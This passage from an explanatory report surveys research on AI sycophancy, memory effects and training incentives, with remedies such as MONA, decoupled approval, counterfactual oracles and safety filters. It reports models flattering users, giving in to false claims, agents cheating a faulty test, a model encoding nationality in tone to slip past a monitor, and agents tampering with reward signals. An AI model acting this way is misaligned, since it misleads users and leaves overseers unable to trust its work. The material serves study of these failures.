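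| Model | False claims, given in by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model's first answer was already wrong. They are also cumulative, so they couldn't have fallen. The conversations in which the model hasn't yet given in are a better guide to whether it becomes more likely to do so as the conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in by turn 10 in 27% of the conversations that got past turn 5, and by turn 15 in 15% of those that got past turn 10. For this model, a long argument mainly gives the user more attempts, though the questions left by then may also be the ones it answers most reliably.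 Gemini 3.1 Pro did become more likely to give in, doing so on 51% of questions in the first five turns and on 86% of the remaining ones in the next five.

Few real users argue one point for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more varied conversations, with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of scenarios. These rates don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in daily use, because the researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and kept the one DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed if it failed only one. This selection may have raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's own rate in particular, since it is also one of the eight models.

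They also report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply. An even spread across the five replies would already put 80% there, and the scenarios were designed to increase the pressure as they went on. Still, a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed nearly all of these failures.

A model may come to agree with a user over the course of a conversation or do so from the first turn. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model did not side with the user at first but did by the end in 44% of five-turn conversations with an opinionated user. This shift was less common when the user raised their view indirectly, but only because the models then tended to concede from the first turn. Overall, the models were more sycophantic with indirect users.

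Rates were much lower for medical questions, where *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 2% to 3% of single-turn tests and 6% to 9% of multi-turn ones. When the user cited several fake sources, the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.1% in single-turn tests but fell from 8.7% to 5.7% in multi-turn ones. A longer exchange can therefore change both how often pressure works and which kinds work.

### What a stored profile adds

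Memory lets an earlier conversation affect a later one, even if the user applies no pressure there. *PersistBench* (2026) describes three ways this produces sycophancy: the model repeats a belief in the user's profile, flatters an identity recorded there, or defers to expertise the user once claimed.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models become more sycophantic when given a user's real conversation history. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot set up for the study their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, based on Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with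 a student's full chat history, and with a short profile based on that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

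For three of the models, a user profile summarising the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, perhaps partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The effect of chat history also does not depend entirely on what it reveals about the user, since unrelated conversations that contained nothing personal raised Gemini's rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15.

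To study what memory systems keep, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a question to which the belief was relevant. With the full conversation in context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistake on 1.6% of moral questions. With notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it did so on 40.2%. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 5.7% to 41.2% on moral questions, but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on science questions.

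These notes averaged only 47 tokens for each moral question. Bensal and colleagues conclude that extraction tends to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or criticised it. But when the user had explicitly admitted the mistake, the sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The models also followed the user when the user was right. On moral questions that a model had at first got wrong, a stored correct belief led it to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time.

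These studies show that stored beliefs can increase agreement, but none measured whether that agreement strengthened the belief and so produced a more one-sided profile. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that every component that lets an agent adapt to its user can also let sycophancy accumulate.

### Agents that see which work gets accepted

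In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents do after they observe what a checking system accepts. The agents observed other agents, and the feedback loop included no human reactions. The study is useful here because the weights stayed fixed while Vaid separately varied what the agents could observe.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. Agents were not allowed to write code to suit particular tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, in which an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with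 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence and no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Another experiment isolated the effect of seeing a cheat by changing only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. GPT-4.1 started at 9% and reached 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

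A teammate's cheat gives an agent both working code and a sign that cheating is tolerated. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. A line saying that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

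The effect persisted while the agent kept the same context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. These notes carried over much less of the effect than Mem0's did, so what memory passes on depends on what an agent or extraction system writes down.

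Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Where the goal comes from when nothing is being trained

During training, the reward determines which behaviour becomes more common. A conversation may have no reward, so something else has to direct the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a model with fixed weights can still adapt to objectives set by the user or to feedback from its surroundings. Habits from earlier training also direct its behaviour.

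The prompt is the easiest of these to test because researchers can change it and leave everything else the same. Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to prioritise accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But the models also became colder, and Gemini's rate of ignoring or misrepresenting what users had told it about themselves rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 list safety constraints before it wrote its tweets, toxicity rose in 42% of runs instead of 76%.

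The measure of success in a prompt can create a goal that the rest of the prompt forbids. Vaid's instructions banned cheating, but one sentence about what the checker accepted was enough to cause it. In Ruth's case, the engineer presumably wants an honest sale, but any reply counts as a success under the instruction, including a reply prompted by an invented deadline.

Other behaviour appears without any such instruction. Tang and colleagues gave their models a minimal system prompt that didn't mention disagreement, and the models still gave in. Among the models with readable reasoning, the reasoning contained the right answer in 50% to 83% of the cases where they adopted a false claim. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Written reasoning may not reflect what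 produced the reply, but ignorance is an unlikely explanation in these cases.

A likelier explanation is that models learn in training to please the user. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rule and the same kind of record as the other models but refused to cheat, which also suggests that earlier training matters.

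Observing people's reactions doesn't by itself give an agent a goal. Suppose a second agent has the same inbox as the first, but the engineer has told it to make sure Ruth can make an informed decision and to send at most one reminder. Both agents could work out from her booking that she answers quickly when there is a deadline, but only the first agent, which has to get a reply, has a use for this.

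The reactions give the agent the means to pursue its goal. An agent that couldn't read its inbox might still send every customer a made-up deadline, but it would never learn that Ruth was afraid of the cold. The goal and the means can be tested separately. If the pressure on Ruth stops when the engineer changes the instruction but leaves the inbox connected, the goal came from the instruction. If the pressure continues under every reasonable instruction, the goal probably came from training. Disconnecting the inbox would show how much the agent's success depended on knowing how Ruth reacted.

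The separation is less clear when a reaction also indicates to the agent what counts as success. The word "accepted" in Vaid's record did this, and a customer's thanks or an employer's praise might do the same. An agent with a vague instruction could then adopt whatever people seem to approve of as its goal, even when its own earlier messages helped produce that approval.

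## Removing the incentive to shape the evaluator

If training has taught an agent to press people like Ruth for a reaction, a better instruction may not stop it. Developers can instead try to change the training so that altering a person no longer increases the agent's reward. The proposed methods break the connection between the changed person and the reward at different points, but all of them leave the agent some ways to affect people.

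### Short horizons

The simplest method is a horizon of one, where the system optimizes only its immediate reward. This takes no extra work to implement and protects Bob, but it also rules out welcome influence, so the trainer never gets Diana to exercise. A short horizon also doesn't help when the harmful action is rewarded immediately, as clickbait is. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives, a myopic system will keep him one, because the reward is +100 for showing him more conspiracy content and −100 for stopping.

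It is also hard to make a system truly myopic. The video site that compared single videos still learned from whole sessions, and population-based training selected for later effects even though each learner's updates were myopic. Designers must also decide what counts as a step. If a step is one email, a horizon of one step rules out planning Thursday's deadline on Wednesday. But if a step is "get a reply from this customer", the whole week of emails to Ruth fits within it, and the same horizon allows everything the agent did to her.

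The effects of a slightly longer horizon are harder to work out than they seem. Suppose an agent counts reward from the current day and the next. On Monday it counts Tuesday's reward, but its action on Tuesday will also take Wednesday's reward into account, so Wednesday's reward indirectly affects which action is best on Monday. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the shorter horizon happens to favour the route that is better in the long run. They still expect longer horizons to generally produce more capable agents, with more scope for exploiting the reward.

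### Replacing observed outcomes with a forecast

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Under MONA, training favours the action a in state s that maximises

r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a),

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

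Suppose an overseer expects exercise to be good for Diana and gives the trainer's nudge an approval of 150. The nudge now scores −100 + 150 = 50, which is higher than the 10 for leaving her on the couch. The same overseer can give the conspiracy theories no approval, so they stay at −100. The two cases could not be told apart from the original rewards alone, so the distinction comes from the overseer's judgement.

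MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through a series of steps, none of which would earn it alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to encourage such hacking. In each environment, both methods used the same scores for each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning counted later scores towards earlier actions.

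In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but nothing scored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to earn the reward for passing them. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. This pattern comes from ten runs of each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had artificially weakened the model at the start by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write a wrong solution.

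The second environment involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewrite. The researchers generated the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It called a Welsh teacher's debts low and her job stable, but described the same figures for an English teacher as needing "careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

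The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code.

The third environment is a grid in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the designers expect one block per episode. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can put both blocks in the hole, and the second point outweighs the penalty if the detour takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and the fully myopic one did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's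 forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

An incentive of this kind doesn't always lead to the behaviour. In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two agents could have earned more by taking turns to win auctions at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents sometimes did this but never settled on it.

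### What the overseer still has to get right

Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making a bad plan sound good to the person who approves it. They say that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply. Much of what went wrong in training on raters was of this kind, because one convincing answer was enough to win approval.

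Approval also has to be based on a forecast rather than an observed result. In another version of the loan test, the researchers approved each summary according to how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision from it. The frozen copy gained nothing from cooperating, but it responded to tone, so summaries whose tone conveyed nationality led to better decisions and got more approval. The hidden code reappeared even though training was still myopic.

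This conflicts with an otherwise sensible remedy for sycophancy, which is to show overseers a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge it. A user who sees that a recommended drug didn't work is harder to win over with flattery. But once approval depends on consequences, an agent can again earn approval by arranging those consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts and would handle single bad answers with other methods, such as giving overseers better help. That makes sense when a long plan is the greater danger, but simulated consequences may be more useful for a chatbot that gives short answers to personal questions.

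MONA's main drawback is that it misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who made the same mistake would have given the move low approval. How much is lost depends on how good the forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect forecasts, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task, and that with forecasts based on how an expert would continue, it does at least as well as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

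### Feedback on an action the system did not take

Under MONA, an action can still corrupt its own approval. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose separating the action the system carries out from the action the supervisor evaluates. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the supervisor's answer, and the action carried out gets no credit.

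Suppose an assistant can either work, which its supervisor values at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor values at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score. If the assistant gets feedback on what it does, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. Now suppose it presses the button 20% of the time, and the feedback is on queries chosen independently of what it does. The button then adds an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the score of either query. A query about working averages 3 and a query about the button averages 2, so training favours work by one point, as it would if the button had no effect on scores.

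Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D building where agents collect apples. The agent receives its score through the distance between two blocks on the floor, and it can push the blocks. The table shows how often agents tampered with the blocks and the average value of the apples they collected. One pair of agents used policy gradients, a method that directly raises the probability of actions that score well.

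| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Value of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary, with a score the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

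Myopic approval alone removed most of the tampering. Agents trained with it didn't seek out the blocks, but they moved them when their route to the apples passed nearby. Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

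These results come from two runs per agent, most of them about 100 million training steps long. A program stood in for the supervisor, and a person couldn't give that much feedback. People may also find it harder to judge actions that never happen, because they have to imagine the results.

The method's guarantee also assumes that the corruption affects every query equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the score only of queries about those same actions. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to the score only when the query is about the button. If the assistant presses it a fraction p of the time, a query about the button averages 10p, while a query about working averages 1. Training then favours work when p is below 10% and the button when p is above 10%.

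Preference shifts often change how people judge only the behavior that caused the shift. Flattery can give someone a taste for flattery, which raises their approval of it but may leave their other views unchanged. Decoupling would then protect against the shift only while flattery stayed rare. Decoupling also cannot stop a reply from persuading the evaluator who reads it, even if the system never sends that reply to a user.

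### Scoring as if the person had not changed

A designer may be happy for a recommender to win loyal readers by serving them well, but not want it to try to change their opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a person's political beliefs, for example, a *delicate* part of the world, because a reward for having the right beliefs is hard to write down and deliberate attempts to change beliefs can easily do harm. Their method rewards an action for its effects through every route except the delicate one. If Z is the delicate part, the score of action a is the total reward that would follow if a had its usual effects on everything else, while Z developed as it would have under some default action.

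They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path, beside a river, earns 10, but a person is standing on it and the agent must first push them into the water. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person in and earns 10. When the person's position is treated as the delicate part, the agent calculates the value of pushing as if the person would still be standing there afterwards. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because the method lets it respond to a change in the person's position but not use that position as a means.

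The designers could score the system using Bob's opinions as they were at the start, so that it would gain nothing by influencing him. A path-specific objective leaves changed tastes out of the score, so unlike Carroll and colleagues' preference-shift penalty, it gives a system no reason either to change people or to keep them the same. It would also give a system no reason to make Diana keener on exercise, unless the designers decided that her attitude to exercise wasn't delicate.

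Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the system was allowed to influence. They compared three ways of estimating how interests would have developed: keeping them fixed, applying a simple rule for how they drift, and simulating random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Context swapping also seemed to reduce the drift at first, but eventually increased it.

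Interests still drifted under all three versions, as they do under any recommender on this site. Accurate recommendations changed interests faster than random ones because accurate recommendations repeat the same topics. Removing the incentive therefore makes people safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the articles they currently find most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's politics would still radicalise them by recommending those articles. Nobody knows how to prove that something is stable, and the researchers point out that several earlier methods, including decoupled approval, also assume stability without saying so.

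The other drawback is that designers need to know what a person's opinions would have been if the system had acted differently and everything else had gone on as it did. Experiments can fully measure this only over a single step, so for longer interactions designers have to rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how people change.

### Answers that earn a reward only when nobody reads them

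Some researchers would rather build systems that only answer questions, known as *oracles*. An oracle can still influence people through its answers. If its score depends on a prediction coming true, it may score higher with a self-fulfilling one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic checker hides the answer from everyone and scores it once the outcome is known. People read the other answers, which earn no reward.

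In their experiment, an oracle predicts companies' profits. When people read the prediction, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. If the oracle predicts 10.5, the company makes exactly 10.5.

Suppose that the checker hides one answer in a hundred, and that a prediction scores 100 minus the square of its error.

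| Prediction | Score if hidden | Score if read | Average if every answer counts | Average if only hidden answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 96.76 | 96.79 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 79.75 | 100 | 99.80 | 0.80 |

The self-fulfilling prediction scores higher when every answer counts, but the prediction of 6 scores higher when only hidden answers count, because nobody reacts to a hidden answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram with two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Only the world where they don't read it has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to control the world where they do.

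The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is slightly different from what people usually ask. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on the ones people read, since it kept predicting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. This can be an advantage for warnings. To prevent an epidemic, a health ministry needs to know what the epidemic will do if nobody hears the forecast.

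The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, the other ninety-nine provide no training data. The checker must be able to score the answer without being open to manipulation itself. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even though the answer is hidden. After an answer has gone to the checker, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle could base its answer on a world where people read the second oracle's answer, and the two could support the same self-fulfilling prophecy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so users can still see every real answer.

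Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that people do read and reward, but that can choose only from a short list of answers considered safe. This limits how it can influence its readers but doesn't remove its incentive to do so. If it picks which share will rise most, investors may buy that share because the oracle named it, and raise its price.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious current proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents as an alternative to AI agents. One part would generate theories that explain a body of data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would judge separately whether the sentence is true. It would therefore have less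 incentive than a chatbot to repeat what people like to hear.

Several features of Bengio and colleagues' proposed Scientist AI are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. It trains on a fixed set of data with "no feedback loop with the outside world", so it can't improve its training score by influencing readers. It keeps no memory between questions. Each question should also have a single correct probability given the data, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. Finally, training favors short theories, and each additional bit of length halves a theory's initial probability. A theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal would start out 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this last argument needs more research.

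One objection is that people act on an oracle's answers, which closes the loop again. Bengio and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that an oracle trained for long-term accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable, and that even one whose only objective is a correct answer may face several predictions that would each come true if announced.

Bengio and colleagues mainly propose asking about a world in which the system's output has no effect, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. This method fails if the data imply that the assumed world is impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X has probability zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero and any answer fits. A question that assumes too strange a world could bring back the freedom to choose that the design is meant to remove. Bengio and colleagues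 would reject such questions and have a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer could do harm.

Users can also build an agent out of the system. A program could repeatedly query the system for what an agent with some goal would do next, carry out the answer and include the result in the next query. The predictor would be unchanged, but the combination would pursue the goal and respond to people's reactions. Bengio and colleagues propose the same safety check for this case, and add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

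In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit Bengio launched to develop the idea, released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its central property is *consequence invariance*, meaning that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that serious harm would require the predictor to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccuracy it would involve. Under the stated assumptions, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident.

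LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The safety case leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the predictor, and it proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system would serve as a guardrail for other AI, which would mean using its answers directly to control agents.

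Consequence invariance could also fail outside the training run. If a company trained several predictors in this way and kept the one whose users renewed most often, it would select for effects on people, as the charity does when it reprints its most profitable letter. Retraining on newer data is less of a worry, because a predictor trained only to fit the data is not rewarded for having influenced people.

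### Restricting closed loops by law

Worley's proposal goes further than any of these designs because it would limit who may build a closed-loop system at all. It would restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that has a human in the loop. Worley suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley doesn't expect this to remove the danger, but guesses it would make the world perhaps 20% safer.

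A commenter replies that the proposal achieves safety by severely limiting what AI can do, and so is a non-starter. Worley agrees that the safety comes from those limits, but answers that most AI safety policies work the same way and suggests that a government might choose this one to slow capabilities down. The loss of capability would be considerable. Read literally, the rule could cover the customer-service agents that improved by writing themselves notes.

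The rule is also poorly suited to the problem of shaped evaluators. Training on paid raters' judgments or thumbs-up ratings already puts people in the loop, and a system can learn to exploit their reactions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the flattering version of GPT-4o and released it. A person in the loop adds safety if they can judge the system by something other than the reactions it has learned to produce in them.

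The commenter who cited process plants also points to ovens, heating systems, self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft that already use closed-loop control. In a plant, engineers rely on the controller's preset limits instead of approving each adjustment, and the commenter wants any rule about human involvement to start from that experience. Engineers can usually say what temperature or pressure is too high, but there is no agreed limit on how far a chatbot may move a person's opinions.

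## Keeping the loop and limiting where it can lead

Bajcsy and Fisac propose limits for AI systems that deal with people, similar to the preset limits in a process plant. They accept that a chatbot will affect its user, and they want designers to model that effect and rule out the worst outcomes. Their framework separates a person's values from their needs. Values go into the reward, where the system can trade one against another. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, become constraints that the system must always satisfy, even if breaking one would earn more reward.

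### A worst-case game in the kitchen

In the microwave example, the state of the world includes which bowls are in the cupboard, and the child's internal state includes whether the child knows that metal sparks in a microwave. The chatbot has direct access to neither, so the analysis runs on the chatbot's own internal state, z. After each exchange, z changes to

z<sub>t+1</sub> = f(z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>),

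where a is the chatbot's reply, h is what the child does, o is anything else the chatbot observes, and f is the chatbot's model of how the situation develops.

The *failure set* contains every z in which, by the chatbot's own assessment, the person may have come to serious harm. Designers can specify some failures in advance, and a user can add others, for instance by mentioning an allergy. Bajcsy and Fisac also hope that models can supply common sense. They gave GPT-4 a conversation in which an assistant helps someone microwave popcorn in a bowl covered with a plate, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate. Bajcsy and Fisac offer this only as anecdotal evidence.

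Designers must also decide which human actions to plan for. Engineers who analyse aircraft collision avoidance assume limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can use. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a set of *allowed* human actions that depends on z. The widest set contains everything a person could do, and a narrower one might exclude knowingly hurting oneself.

The analysis then becomes a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who picks the worst allowed human behaviour. A *safety margin* ℓ(z) measures the distance from failure and is negative inside the failure set. The value of a starting state is

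V(z<sub>0</sub>) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>h</sub> min<sub>t≥0</sub> ℓ(z<sub>t</sub>).

Read from right to left, the formula takes the closest the conversation ever comes to failure, then the allowed human behavior that makes this worst, and then the AI policy π that does best in that worst case. The AI has a way of replying that avoids failure under every allowed human behavior if and only if V is zero or more.

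Suppose the margin is 1 while the child is safe and −1 once a metal bowl is in a running microwave, and that the child won't write again until the popcorn is done. The worst case then depends on the reply and on what the designers assume about the child.

| Assumption about the child | Worst case after "take a bowl" | Worst case after "take a microwave-safe bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions but may otherwise pick any bowl | −1 | 1 |
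| May ignore instructions | −1 | −1 |
| Never picks a metal bowl | 1 | 1 |

The warning matters only under the assumption in the top row. If the child may ignore instructions, no reply is safe, not even a refusal to help, because the child could microwave a metal bowl anyway. If the designers assume that children never pick metal bowls, both replies pass the analysis, but a child who does pick one is unprotected. "Take a bowl" is also acceptable if the child always checks in before pressing start, because the chatbot can still ask about the bowl in its next message.

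Control engineers without good models of people have usually assumed worst-case human behavior, which makes their machines overcautious. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for many different ways a person might respond, and using these responses to set more realistic limits.

### What the filter guarantees

A chatbot that only played this game would be safe but of little use. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore keep the safe policy in reserve and wrap the ordinary chatbot in a *safety filter*, which has three parts:

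- The *fallback policy* tries only to avoid failure and ignores the user's task.
- The *monitor*, Δ(z, a), predicts whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after the chatbot's proposed reply a.
- The *intervention rule* lets the reply through if the answer is yes and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's own reply.

By their Theorem 1, if a conversation starts in a state from which the monitor predicts that the fallback will succeed, the filtered system stays out of the failure set at every later step, for any chatbot and any allowed human behaviour. The filter lets a reply through only if the fallback would still work afterwards, so the fallback remains available at each step. When the next reply would change that, the filter uses the fallback instead.

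This is attractive because the filter is meant to work with "any chatbot". It could be added to a model whose training had rewarded flattery, without first removing the incentive to flatter. The fallback doesn't need to be good, but with a poor one the filter has to intervene earlier and more often.

The theorem has demanding assumptions, however. The monitor and the model f must predict correctly, and the person must stay within the allowed behaviour. The guarantee also covers only failures that the AI can recognise, because it keeps z, the AI's own estimate, out of the failure set, which is the same problem as the lamp under the thermostat. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect how it has affected the user. Slow influence would be even harder to detect, because someone changed by months of flattery may seem content, and the chatbot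 has little other evidence than their reactions.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect that filters built from learned models will offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Even a high-confidence statistical assurance does not rule out a very rare disaster.

### A guardrail that learned to persuade

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built filters of this kind for language models. Most existing guardrails detect a bad output and block it, but when a car is heading for an obstacle, refusing to steer causes the crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small Llama model with one billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to predict failures and choose a recovery.

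In the first test, ReGuard drove a simulated car, with the obstacles described in text. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 set to minimal thinking and 85.2% for a guardrail with direct access to the simulator's data. In a shopping test, ReGuard got seven of eight carts under a $50 budget, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama model got five.

The driving test also supports the argument for looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to check only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Together they barely improved on having no guardrail, because the monitor often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable.

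ReGuard's monitor falls well short of what Theorem 1 requires, detecting only 56% of the actions after which the recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues also left out the imaginary opponent. In their value function, the AI maximises its closest distance from failure in a world that responds in a fixed way, so the results don't cover the worst that a person might do.

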